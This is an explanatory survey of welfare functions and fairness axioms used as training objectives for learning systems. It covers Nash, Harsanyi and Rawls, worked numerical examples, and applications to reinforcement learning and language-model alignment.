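# Welfare functions and fairness axioms as objectives for learning systems

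## Welfare functions, axioms and training objectives

A welfare function combines the utilities of several parties into a single number, which can be used to rank outcomes that favor different parties. Economists developed welfare functions to compare states of a society, such as distributions of income, and bargaining theorists developed closely related rules for sharing the gains from an agreement. Machine learning researchers have borrowed both as training objectives. A learning system that serves several people, groups or tasks has to trade one party's gain against another's, and a welfare function makes explicit how much gain to one party offsets a loss to another. Economists judge welfare functions by axioms, which are short conditions that a function either meets or fails. For example, one axiom requires that swapping the parties' names not change the ranking.

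Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the practical problem with an imaginary logistics company. The company deploys a learning agent to maximise completed deliveries. The number of deliveries rises, but the agent concentrates on dense areas where deliveries are easy, and complaints arrive from places where service has become much worse. When the engineers raise the reward for the neglected places, the agent neglects others instead. The optimisation works as intended, but the objective is flawed because it counts total deliveries regardless of who receives them.

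Designers who do not explicitly choose a welfare function still end up using one. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that a classifier maximising average accuracy already maximises a welfare function in which correct predictions are the only source of utility and every person has the same weight.

### From several parties to one objective

Let π stand for a policy or a trained model, and let uᵢ(π) be the utility that party i gets from it. The list u(π) = (u₁(π), …, uₙ(π)) is the utility vector. The feasible set U contains every utility vector that some available policy or model produces. Some vectors in U are wasteful, in that another vector in U makes some party better off and none worse off. The vectors that remain after one discards these form the Pareto frontier. Efficiency is a matter of reaching the frontier, and equity is a matter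 of where on it to stop. A welfare function W settles both when training solves the problem

maximise W(u₁(π), …, uₙ(π)) over all available π.

If the system may follow one policy with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, its expected utilities are a weighted average of the two policies' utility vectors. Every point on the line between two feasible vectors is therefore feasible, so U is convex. Bargaining theory combines such a set with a disagreement point d, the utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies both to learning, where U is the set of achievable returns and d is a fallback for each agent "which a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit".

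The entries measure different things in different kinds of learning. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, they are usually returns. Fan and colleagues replace the single reward with a vector that has one component per user. User i's discounted return Gᵢ is the sum of that user's rewards over an episode, with later ones counting for less, and the agent learns a policy that maximises the expected value of W(G₁, …, Gₙ). *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages each return first and then applies W to the averages, which is a different objective whenever W is not linear. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the parties are the learning agents themselves.

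*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) minimises prediction error in supervised learning, subject to a floor on welfare. Each person i has a benefit bᵢ that rises with their prediction relative to the true label. For a salary model, bᵢ might be the predicted salary minus the deserved one, plus 1. Welfare is the average of these benefits after each is raised to a fixed power between 0 and 1.

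Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, works with losses directly. Each entry is one group's expected loss, and training minimises an aggregate of these, which Cousins calls malfare. Losses cannot in general be turned into utilities by negating them or subtracting them from a constant, because most welfare functions need non-negative entries and a loss such as squared error has no upper limit. The same approach applies to a model that learns several tasks, with one loss per task.

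For language models, the natural entries come from reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to score another model's outputs. A developer could fit one reward model per annotator and let uᵢ be the average score that annotator i's reward model gives to the policy's answers. Rosenfeld and Xu observe that most alignment research uses one scalar reward for everybody, though some recent work uses several. *GTAlign* (2025), for example, unusually counts the language model as a second party alongside the user. Its objective is the square root of U × L, where U is the user's welfare and L is a welfare score for the language model.

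### The main welfare functions

Six rules recur in this literature.

- The sum, or utilitarian welfare: W(u) = u₁ + … + uₙ. The mean ranks vectors in the same way.
- Nash welfare: the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, W(u) = (u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ). If every fallback is zero, this is the product of the utilities. Its nth root, the geometric mean, gives the same ranking.
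- Maximin, or egalitarian welfare: W(u) = min(u₁, …, uₙ), the utility of the worst-off party.
- Leximin: compare the lowest utilities; if they tie, compare the second lowest, then the third lowest, and so on. Leximin ranks all utility vectors, but no formula that assigns each vector one real number reproduces the ranking.
- Generalised Gini welfare: sort the utilities from lowest to highest, u₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎, and take W(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with weights that add up to 1 and satisfy w₁ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0. The largest weight goes to whoever is worst off.
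- The power mean: W(u) = ((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p). At p = 1 it is the ordinary mean, in the limit p = 0 the geometric mean, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum.

Several of these welfare functions include others as special cases. Generalised Gini welfare is the mean when the weights are equal and the minimum when all the weight is on the lowest entry. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the generalised Gini ranking becomes leximin as the ratio of each weight to the next grows without limit. Papers parameterise the power mean in different ways. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when generative AI tools should ask users for clarification, uses an inequality-aversion parameter γ, which gives the sum at γ = 0, Nash welfare at γ = 1 and maximin at infinity. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust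 Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) adds weights for the groups.

A small example shows how much the rules differ. A system can follow one of three policies, A, B and C, which give its two users utilities of (10, 1), (6, 4) and (4.5, 4.5). Both users have a fallback utility of zero. The lower half of the table shows the same policies with the second user's utility recorded in units one tenth the size, which makes that user's figures ten times larger. Bold marks each rule's choice.

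| Policy | Utilities | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| B | (6, 4) | 10 | **24** | 4 |
| C | (4.5, 4.5) | 9 | 20.25 | **4.5** |
| A, new units | (10, 10) | 20 | 100 | **10** |
| B, new units | (6, 40) | 46 | **240** | 6 |
| C, new units | (4.5, 45) | **49.5** | 202.5 | 4.5 |

In the original units, policy A has the highest sum, B the highest product and C the highest minimum. In the new units, C has the highest sum and A the highest minimum, while B still has the highest product. The change of units makes neither user better or worse off. The rules still disagree if the system may mix the three policies and W applies to expected utilities, because in both sets of units each rule's pure policy scores higher than every mixture.

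Generalised Gini welfare can select any of the three policies, depending on the weight w given to the worse-off user, with 1 − w given to the other. In the original units, policy A scores 10 − 9w, B scores 6 − 2w and C scores 4.5. A therefore has the highest score when w is below 4/7, B when w is between 4/7 and 3/4, and C when w is above 3/4.

During training, the rules differ in how they weight the parties' gradients. The sum gives each party's gradient a weight of 1. The logarithm of the product gives party i a weight of 1/uᵢ, so at policy A a small improvement for the second user counts ten times as much as an equal improvement for the first. The minimum puts all the weight on whoever is worst off, and generalised Gini welfare assigns fixed weights by rank.

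Inequality indices resemble these rules, but they measure how evenly utility is distributed and ignore its overall level. Heidari and colleagues compare a model that gives five people 0.8 each with one that gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first model scores better on an inequality index, although four people do better under the second and the fifth loses only 0.02. A welfare function built from such an index must therefore also include the level of utility. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this for the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, by multiplying mean utility by one minus the coefficient. For two parties this is generalised Gini welfare with weights 3/4 and 1/4, under which B and C tie.

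### The axioms

Pareto efficiency has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, if u′ᵢ > uᵢ for every party i, then W(u′) > W(u). Under the strong form, W(u′) > W(u) whenever u′ᵢ ≥ uᵢ for every party and the inequality is strict for at least one. A system that maximises a function with the weak property never chooses a vector when another available vector is better for everybody. With the strong property, it also never chooses a vector when another available one is better for at least one party and worse for none. Machine learning papers tend to call either condition monotonicity. Heidari and colleagues describe the weak form, and Fan and colleagues describe the strong form.

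Maximin has only the weak property, since it ranks (1, 1) and (1, 10) as equals. Nash welfare has the strong property when everyone's welfare is positive, but not when anyone's is 0. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) says of the product and the minimum: "One person with welfare 0 forces both objective functions to be 0". Raising anyone else's welfare then leaves both unchanged. Cousins therefore states strict monotonicity only for vectors without zeros.

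Symmetry means that W(u_σ(1), …, u_σ(n)) = W(u) for every reordering σ of the parties. Social choice theorists call it anonymity, and machine learning researchers often call it impartiality. Symmetry and Pareto efficiency together can rule out some outcomes. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, consider a game with two efficient outcomes, (15, 10) and (1, 11). By symmetry (1, 11) is exactly as good as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players, so no symmetric and efficient welfare function can choose (1, 11). This argument only works when a reordering of one payoff vector is Pareto-dominated by another, so it eliminates none of A, B and C. The sum, the product and the minimum are all symmetric and at least weakly efficient, yet each makes a different choice, so these two axioms cannot decide among them.

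The transfer principle, which economists also call the Pigou-Dalton principle, holds that moving utility from a better-off party j to a worse-off party i without reversing their order does not lower W. The transfer replaces uᵢ by uᵢ + δ and uⱼ by uⱼ − δ, where uᵢ < uⱼ and 0 < δ ≤ (uⱼ − uᵢ)/2. Many papers, including those by Fan and colleagues and Heidari and colleagues, use a strict form in which W must rise. The sum of utilities satisfies the weak form but not the strict one, because a transfer leaves the total unchanged. For example, the sum is the same whether half a population is at 1 and half at 0 or everyone is at 0.5. When the entries are losses, the inequality must be reversed, and Cousins restates the principle so that evening out the losses never raises malfare.

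Even the strict transfer principle does not determine which of the three policies is best, because it applies only to transfers that preserve the total. Moving from A to B takes 4 from the first user and gives only 3 to the second. Generalised Gini welfare with positive, strictly decreasing weights satisfies strong Pareto efficiency, symmetry and the strict transfer principle, yet it can rank A, B or C highest, depending on the weights.

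Continuity rules out jumps in the ranking. It requires that, for every vector u, the set of vectors at least as good as u and the set of vectors at most as good as u are both closed, meaning that they contain their own limits. Leximin violates this axiom because it ranks (1 + ε, 2) above (1, 5) for every ε > 0, however small, but ranks (1, 2) below (1, 5). If a learning system applies leximin to utilities estimated from samples, an arbitrarily small error in one person's estimate can reverse a ranking that involves large stakes for someone else.

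A rule is scale invariant if multiplying each party's utilities by its own positive constant cᵢ rescales the rule's choice in the same way. If F(U) is the vector the rule chooses from U, this means F(cU) = cF(U). Maximizing the product is scale invariant because the rescaling multiplies every score by the same constant, c₁ × … × cₙ. Nash's version also allows adding a constant to a party's utilities, with the disagreement point shifted to match. Fan and colleagues say the practical appeal of scale invariance is that nobody has to tune the relative scales of the rewards. As the example showed, the sum and the minimum are not scale invariant, but both satisfy a much weaker condition, independence of common scale, which only covers multiplying all parties' utilities by the same factor.

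Separability, or independence of unconcerned agents, means that a party who gets the same under two options does not affect how those options rank. Let (u |ᵢ a) be the vector u with its ith entry replaced by a. Separability requires that, for all u, v, a and c, W(u |ᵢ a) ≤ W(v |ᵢ a) exactly when W(u |ᵢ c) ≤ W(v |ᵢ c). The sum and the product satisfy this, since the fixed entry adds the same amount to both sides or multiplies both by the same factor. The minimum does not, because adding a third user who gets 1 under every option makes A, B and C all tie at 1.

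Generalised Gini welfare fails more severely. Take the weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the third user gets 0 under every policy, A, B and C score 1.4, 2.2 and 2.25, so C wins. If the third user gets 20 under every policy, they score 6.5, 6.4 and 6.05, so A wins. The third user's utility changes the choice even though no policy affects it, because it changes the ranks, and hence the weights, of the other two users. This is a defect if one thinks a person's claim should not vary with how many others are worse off.

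The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, comes from bargaining theory. If a feasible set V lies inside U, has the same disagreement point and contains F(U), then F(V) = F(U), so deleting options that were not chosen does not change the choice. Any rule that maximises a fixed welfare function satisfies this axiom, because the best vector in U is also the best in any part of U that contains it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates it. As Garrido-Merchán describes it, this rule chooses the point on the frontier where all parties get the same fraction of the best that each could get. If the system can mix A, B and C freely, the users' best possible utilities are 10 and 4.5, and the rule chooses about (7.1, 3.2). Deleting every mixture that gives the first user more than 8 leaves that choice available but lowers the first user's best to 8, and the rule then chooses about (6.5,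 3.6).

### Arrow's condition of the same name

Kenneth Arrow also used the phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives", for a condition on rankings. It compares two situations with the same options but different preferences, whereas Nash's axiom compares two feasible sets under the same preferences. If every individual ranks x against y the same way in both situations, Arrow's condition requires the collective ranking of x against y to be the same too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the example of an election in which three voters rank four candidates. A first place earns four points, a second place three, and so on. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by 11 points to 10. One voter, who had ranked the runner-up first and the leader second, then moves the leader to last place. Every voter still ranks these two candidates in the same order, but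 the runner-up now wins by 10 points to 9. This violates Arrow's condition. Nash's axiom does not apply, because no candidate has been removed.

Arrow's theorem shows that with more than two alternatives, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking while respecting unanimous strict preferences, having no dictator and meeting Arrow's independence condition. Utilities that record how much each person gains or loses, and not just how they rank the alternatives, offer a way around this result, but Amartya Sen proved that they help only if these gains and losses can be compared across people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider using this richer information the most promising way around the theorem. A training objective that aggregates numerical utilities takes this approach, whether or not its designer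 can justify the comparisons.

### Rules against axioms

Researchers in machine learning use axioms to select objectives. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, object that an average score across decision makers can improve while one of them loses heavily. They state four axioms, including efficiency, symmetry and a preference for balance, and prove that a score based on the Nash product satisfies all four. Stronger sets of axioms can rule out all but one function or one family of functions. Nash's theorem leaves only the product, Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum from conditions on choice under risk, and a theorem by Cousins leaves only the power means.

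The table assumes a closed, bounded and convex feasible set, a fallback of zero, strictly positive utilities and at least three parties. For generalised Gini welfare, it also assumes positive and strictly decreasing weights. Under the transfer principle, "weak" means that a transfer never lowers welfare but may leave it unchanged, and "strict" means that it always raises welfare. When several vectors tie for best, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA, in the bargaining sense) means that those still available after the feasible set shrinks remain the best.

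| Rule | Weak Pareto | Strong Pareto | Symmetry | Continuity | Transfer principle | Scale invariance | Separability | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | yes | yes | yes | yes | weak | no | yes | yes |
| Nash welfare | yes | yes | yes | yes | strict | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximin | yes | no | yes | yes | weak | no | no | yes |
| Leximin | yes | yes | yes | no | strict | no | yes | yes |
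| Generalised Gini | yes | yes | yes | yes | strict | no | no | yes |
| Power mean, p < 1 and p ≠ 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | strict | no | yes | yes |

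## The case for maximising the sum of utilities

Utilitarians hold that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total wellbeing. A unit of wellbeing counts the same whoever enjoys it, so larger gains to others always justify a loss to one party. Jeremy Bentham, who popularised the doctrine, told readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on everyone concerned. But Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no argument in Bentham for adding these effects rather than combining them some other way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit the economist John Harsanyi with supplying the missing arguments in the 1950s.

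### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. One premise is that each party's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. The ranking covers every pair of lotteries and is transitive. It satisfies independence, meaning that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. It is also continuous, so if a party prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is better than M and another is worse. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone with such a ranking acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

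The theorem also assumes that a social planner ranks the same lotteries and satisfies the same axioms, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every party is. Economists call this last condition Pareto indifference. It follows that the planner's utility function is

V = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where uᵢ is party i's utility function and the a's and b are constants. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, also state a version in which the planner prefers any lottery that is better for some party and at least as good for the rest. All the weights can then be positive.

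The reason is easiest to see with two parties. Let each party's utility run from 0 to 1, and suppose every combination of the two is possible. By Pareto indifference, the planner's utility depends only on the pair (u₁, u₂), so it can be written V(u₁, u₂). Set V(0, 0) = 0 and compare two lotteries:

- L gives (u₁, u₂) or (0, 0), each with probability ½.
- M gives (u₁, 0) or (0, u₂), each with probability ½.

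Under both lotteries the parties' expected utilities are u₁/2 and u₂/2. Both parties are therefore indifferent, so the planner must be too, and V(u₁, u₂) = V(u₁, 0) + V(0, u₂). Both parties are also indifferent between (u₁, 0) for certain and a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability u₁ and (0, 0) otherwise, so V(u₁, 0) = u₁V(1, 0). Similarly, V(0, u₂) = u₂V(0, 1). Writing a₁ for V(1, 0) and a₂ for V(0, 1), we get V(u₁, u₂) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂.

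This condenses a proof that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give for two people dividing fruit. They note that Harsanyi assumed outcomes can be freely combined but didn't state this assumption explicitly until 1992. Other proofs avoid the assumption, but then the weights are not unique.

The premises also rule out preferring L to M. Under L the parties do well or badly together, while under M one always wins and the other always loses. Neither party minds which lottery they face, but a planner who maximises the expected product of utilities prefers L, because the product is always 0 under M. Anyone who thinks this preference reasonable has to reject a premise. Peter Diamond, for example, rejected independence for the planner in 1967. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities, and *utilitarianism with and without expected utility* objects that in real decisions people often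 have no idea what the probabilities are.

### Weights and units

The premises do not make the weights equal or give the parties a common unit. If someone records one party's utilities in units a tenth the size, the theorem still holds, with that party's weight a tenth as large. In the running example, where policies A, B and C give two users (10, 1), (6, 4) and (4.5, 4.5), a weighted sum can select any of the three depending on the weights, as can generalised Gini welfare. However, the theorem requires the planner to use the same weights for every decision.

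For this reason, Weymark's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* calls the resulting rules "weighted utilitarian". Greaves accepts the point, and Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that unequal weights are a weakness from a utilitarian perspective.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights from impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. Let U₁(w) and U₂(w) be the weighted amounts that the first and second party add to the planner's total at wellbeing level w. Impartiality requires U₁(w) + U₂(v) = U₁(v) + U₂(w) for all levels w and v. The difference between U₂ and U₁ is therefore the same at every level, and a constant difference never affects a choice. The argument works only if wellbeing is comparable between people, which many economists have doubted.

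### Whether the utilities measure wellbeing

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem is "primarily a representation theorem". Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are numbers assigned so that their expected values match a person's ranking of lotteries, and wellbeing may follow a different scale. Suppose two people each have utility equal to the square root of their wellbeing, and compare wellbeing levels of (5, 5) with (10, 0). Total wellbeing is 10 in both cases, but the sum of utilities is about 4.47 for (5, 5) and 3.16 for (10, 0). A planner who prefers (5, 5) for this reason satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises but is not a utilitarian. Philosophers call such a planner a prioritarian, meaning someone who gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off.

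Weymark added that even the linear form is a convention. Any increasing transformation of a party's utilities preserves that party's ranking, but if the transformation is nonlinear, the planner's function is no longer linear in the transformed utilities.

A blog post, *Harsanyi's trick*, makes a related complaint with an example about holidays. Suppose the value of a holiday depends only on its remoteness and duration, and define the remoteness of a lottery between two holidays as the average of their remoteness. Together with expected utility, these assumptions make value linear in remoteness, whether remoteness is measured in kilometres or in the logarithm of kilometres, but value cannot be linear in both. The averaging step is more than a convention because it rules out declining marginal value. For a person's utility, the step is legitimate if the scale already comes from that person's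 ranking of lotteries, so the example again raises Sen's question of whether that scale measures wellbeing.

In a reply that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi wrote that if planners already use these utilities to represent people's interests, refusing to call them welfare would be an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves defends him on different grounds, arguing that before expected utility theory the word "wellbeing" did not refer to any one numerical scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but "twice as large a gain" had several possible meanings, much as "a box twice the size" could mean one with twice the height or twice the volume. Harsanyi chose one of these meanings, and she considers the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup".

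Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen with a proof. They start from an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, w₁ + … + wₙ, and assume that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. By the theorem, a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities must rank the riskless outcomes in the same way. Each uᵢ is an increasing function of wᵢ, so there are functions f, f₁, …, fₙ for which

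f(w₁ + … + wₙ) = f₁(w₁) + … + fₙ(wₙ).

If the parties' wellbeing can vary independently, the only continuous solutions are straight lines with a common slope, so wellbeing and von Neumann-Morgenstern utility differ at most in their zero point and unit. This rebuts the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, which is all Fleurbaey and Mongin set out to do. It gives a prioritarian no reason to become a utilitarian, because a prioritarian does not start by adding up wellbeing.

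The objection also matters for language models. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify training on weighted sums of individual utilities. In the paper's model, the probability that a person picks one answer over another rises with the difference between the two utilities. That difference measures how reliably the person prefers an answer, whereas Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles. Applying the theorem to scores a model learns from comparisons therefore requires the further assumption that the two scales agree.

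### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had published another argument in 1953. In it, a rational observer has an equal chance of becoming each of the n people affected, with that person's tastes and circumstances. An observer who was certain to become person i would rank lotteries as person i does. The observer's expected utility is then (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n, where vᵢ is person i's utility function placed on the observer's scale. If the figures in the running example are already on that scale, policy A is worth 5.5 to the observer, B is worth 5 and C is worth 4.5.

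John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) but reached a different conclusion. In his version, the people behind the veil of ignorance represent social classes, may not use probabilities, and follow maximin, which selects C. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) treats the disagreement as one about decisions under ignorance, where no probabilities are available. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, including maximin and the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely.

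Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi and call Rawls's reason for excluding probabilities spurious. Harsanyi can stipulate the equal chances to express the idea that everybody counts equally, so they need not be a guess made in ignorance. His observer is as cautious as the people concerned, because their attitudes to risk shape the functions vᵢ, whereas maximin imposes extreme caution on everyone.

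Harsanyi also endorsed an argument by Marcus Fleming that uses no probabilities. With at least three parties, separability and some technical conditions imply that the planner maximises a sum of some function of each party's utility. Maximising Nash welfare, the product of utilities, is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms, so this argument supports Nash welfare as much as the plain sum.

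### Average loss as a sum of utilities

Ordinary supervised training already maximises a sum. Given m examples, the learner chooses the model h that minimises

(ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₘ), yₘ))/m,

where ℓ measures the error on one example. If the utility of an example is minus its loss, training maximises total utility and counts each example once. The sum accepts negative entries, so it avoids the difficulty that other welfare functions have with losses.

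Counting each example once gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data. If 900 examples come from one group and 100 from another, a fall of 0.02 in the larger group's average loss outweighs any rise of less than 0.18 in the smaller group's.

Whether minimising average loss is utilitarian depends on the definition of utility. Many classifiers and language models are trained to minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Minimising this average maximises the sum of log p, and therefore also the product of the probabilities. The same training maximises the utilitarian sum if utility is log p, and Nash welfare (the product of utilities) if utility is p.

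Rosenfeld and Xu argue that designers should choose the weights openly. They write welfare as the expected value of w(x)u(x, y; π), where u is the utility that a person with features x and label y gets from policy π, and w(x) is a weight set by a social planner. In their account, better optimisation and generalisation and more expressive models serve efficiency, because they increase the number of people who get correct predictions. The weights w(x) determine who those people are, which is a question of equity.

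Rosenfeld and Xu also consider an objective in which the value v of a correct prediction varies from person to person. This is still a utilitarian sum, with more realistic utilities. Unlike ordinary weighted training, it gives people a reason to exaggerate v if they know that the v they state affects the predictions.

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) had earlier made one such weight explicit in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*. In their setting, an institution selects individuals, and selecting someone yields a profit p and changes social welfare by w. The institution maximises (1 − α) times expected profit plus α times expected welfare, where welfare is a sum over individuals. If it knows p and w, the best policy selects a person exactly when (1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0, and raising α from 0 to 1 traces out the Pareto frontier. If it has only estimates, the loss from relying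 on them is at most (1 − α) times the average absolute error in p plus α times the average absolute error in w. Rolf and colleagues applied the method to about 40,000 videos that YouTube had recommended and found that it could raise average quality substantially with almost no loss of engagement.

### Practical advantages

The rule that Rolf and colleagues derive can be applied to one person at a time because the objective is linear. Wojtowicz and colleagues get a similar simplification for language models. They describe each answer by a list of features and assume that person i's utility is a weighted total of those features, with weight vector θᵢ. The sum of everyone's utilities then has the same form, with the average of the θᵢ as its weight vector. Finding the best model becomes a linear optimisation problem over a convex set, for which economists and computer scientists have well-developed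 tools.

In reinforcement learning, the sum has the further advantage of being additive over time. Let rᵢ,ₜ be party i's reward at step t, and let γ be the discount factor. Then

Σᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗrᵢ,ₜ] = E[Σₜ γᵗ(Σᵢ rᵢ,ₜ)].

A designer can therefore add the parties' rewards at each step and give the total to any standard algorithm. This does not work for maximising the product of the parties' total rewards. If two parties receive rewards of (1, 0) at one step and (0, 1) at the next, the product of their undiscounted totals is 1, but the product at each step is 0. An agent that maximises the product has to keep track of what each party has already received.

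### Indifference to who gets what

The best-known objection to the sum also follows from its linearity. A model that maximises the sum always selects the option with the higher total, however small the margin, and never compensates a party for earlier losses. In the running example, it selects policy A, which gives the first user 10 and the second 1, for a total of 11. Policy B gives the first user 6 and the second 4, for a total of 10.

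Utilitarians reply that concern for the worse-off belongs in the utilities. If the figures stand for money or deliveries, each further unit usually benefits a person less than the one before, and the utilities should reflect this. If utility is the square root of each figure, the totals for A, B and C are about 4.16, 4.45 and 4.24, so B has the highest total. If the figures already measure wellbeing, they already account for diminishing returns, and the first user loses more in moving from A to B than the second gains.

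Suppose, following Harsanyi's framework, that each user could choose between a coin toss for 10 or 1 and a coin toss for 6 or 4. If the figures are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, both users prefer the toss for 10 or 1, so a planner who chooses B is more cautious on their behalf than they would be for themselves. Critics answer that a gambler who loses at least had a chance of winning, whereas under A the second user gets less so that the first can have more.

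The utilitarian reply also has a practical drawback for a learning system. Suppose a neighbourhood's utility is the square root of the number of deliveries it receives in an episode. The first delivery adds 1 and the tenth only about 0.16, so the reward for a delivery depends on how many came before. The designer can still use a standard algorithm by adding each neighbourhood's running total to the agent's observations, but the agent then needs the same kind of record as it would to maximise the product of utilities.

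## The case for maximising the product of gains

Maximising the sum of utilities requires a common unit for everybody's utility, but John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem does not. Nash asked how two people should share the gains from an agreement, and proved that maximising the product of their gains over the disagreement point is the only solution that satisfies four axioms.

### Nash's theorem

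Nash assumed that the feasible set U is convex, closed and bounded, and that it contains a vector that gives both parties more utility than the disagreement point d. A solution F selects one vector from U for every such bargaining problem. Nash required F to satisfy Pareto efficiency, scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and symmetry. Symmetry here means that if swapping the parties leaves U and d unchanged, both parties get the same utility.

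The running example shows how the proof works. Policies A, B and C give two users (10, 1), (6, 4) and (4.5, 4.5), and both users have a fallback of zero. B has the highest product of gains, even if the system can mix the policies. Any F that satisfies the axioms must choose B, for the following reasons.

1. Divide the first user's utilities by 6 and the second user's by 4. B becomes (1, 1), A becomes about (1.67, 0.25) and C becomes (0.75, 1.125). By scale invariance, F chooses B in the original problem exactly when it chooses (1, 1) in the rescaled one.
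2. The two entries add up to 2 for B, about 1.92 for A and about 1.88 for C. Every mixture therefore lies in the triangle of non-negative vectors whose entries add up to at most 2.
3. Treat the whole triangle as a bargaining problem. Efficiency restricts the choice to the edge where the entries add up to exactly 2, and symmetry then selects the midpoint, (1, 1).
4. The rescaled set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, F chooses (1, 1) from the rescaled set too, and therefore B from the original one.

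The second step works for every convex set. Suppose the entries of some rescaled vector v added up to more than 2. Moving a small fraction ε of the way from (1, 1) to v would multiply the product by about 1 + ε(v₁ + v₂ − 2), which is more than 1. The new point would be feasible because the set is convex, so (1, 1) would not have the highest product.

The theorem needs all four axioms. Without efficiency, F could leave everyone at the disagreement point in every problem. Without symmetry, F could maximise a product in which the parties' gains have different exponents. Leximin satisfies every axiom except scale invariance, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies every axiom except independence of irrelevant alternatives.

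Independence of irrelevant alternatives has drawn the most criticism. It allows the proof to solve the actual problem by referring to a triangle that includes options nobody has. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote William Thomson's objection: if most of the options that disappear favoured a particular party, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" A defender can answer that rejecting the axiom lets the relative merits of two outcomes depend on what other options were available.

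Nakada and Nakamura also outline a proof that does not need convexity, which matters when a designer must pick one of several trained models and cannot mix them. They let F choose several vectors at once and strengthen the independence axiom to match. With efficiency and continuity, F's choices then come from a complete ranking of utility vectors. Multiplying a party's utility by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so scale invariance means that the ranking depends only on differences between logarithms. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti's implies that such a ranking follows a weighted sum of logarithms. Symmetry makes the weights equal, so the ranking follows the product of utilities.

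### From a bargain to a ranking of policies

In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) moved the idea from bargaining to social choice. They replaced the disagreement point with an "origin", assumed to be one of the worst states for every individual. Only the ranking by the product of everyone's gains over this origin meets their criteria.

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this theorem to a learning agent that serves n parties. The agent acts in episodes of H steps. Each party has its own reward function, and its utility is its expected total reward over an episode. Mandal and Gan impose four axioms on a function W that scores policies:

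- Pareto optimality, in the strong form.
- Anonymity, or symmetry.
- Continuity: if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score as it does.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: if the ratio of each party's utility under one policy to its utility under another is the same in two situations, the two policies rank the same way in both.

They prove that W must then rank policies by the product of the parties' utilities, provided that every state offers at least four actions.

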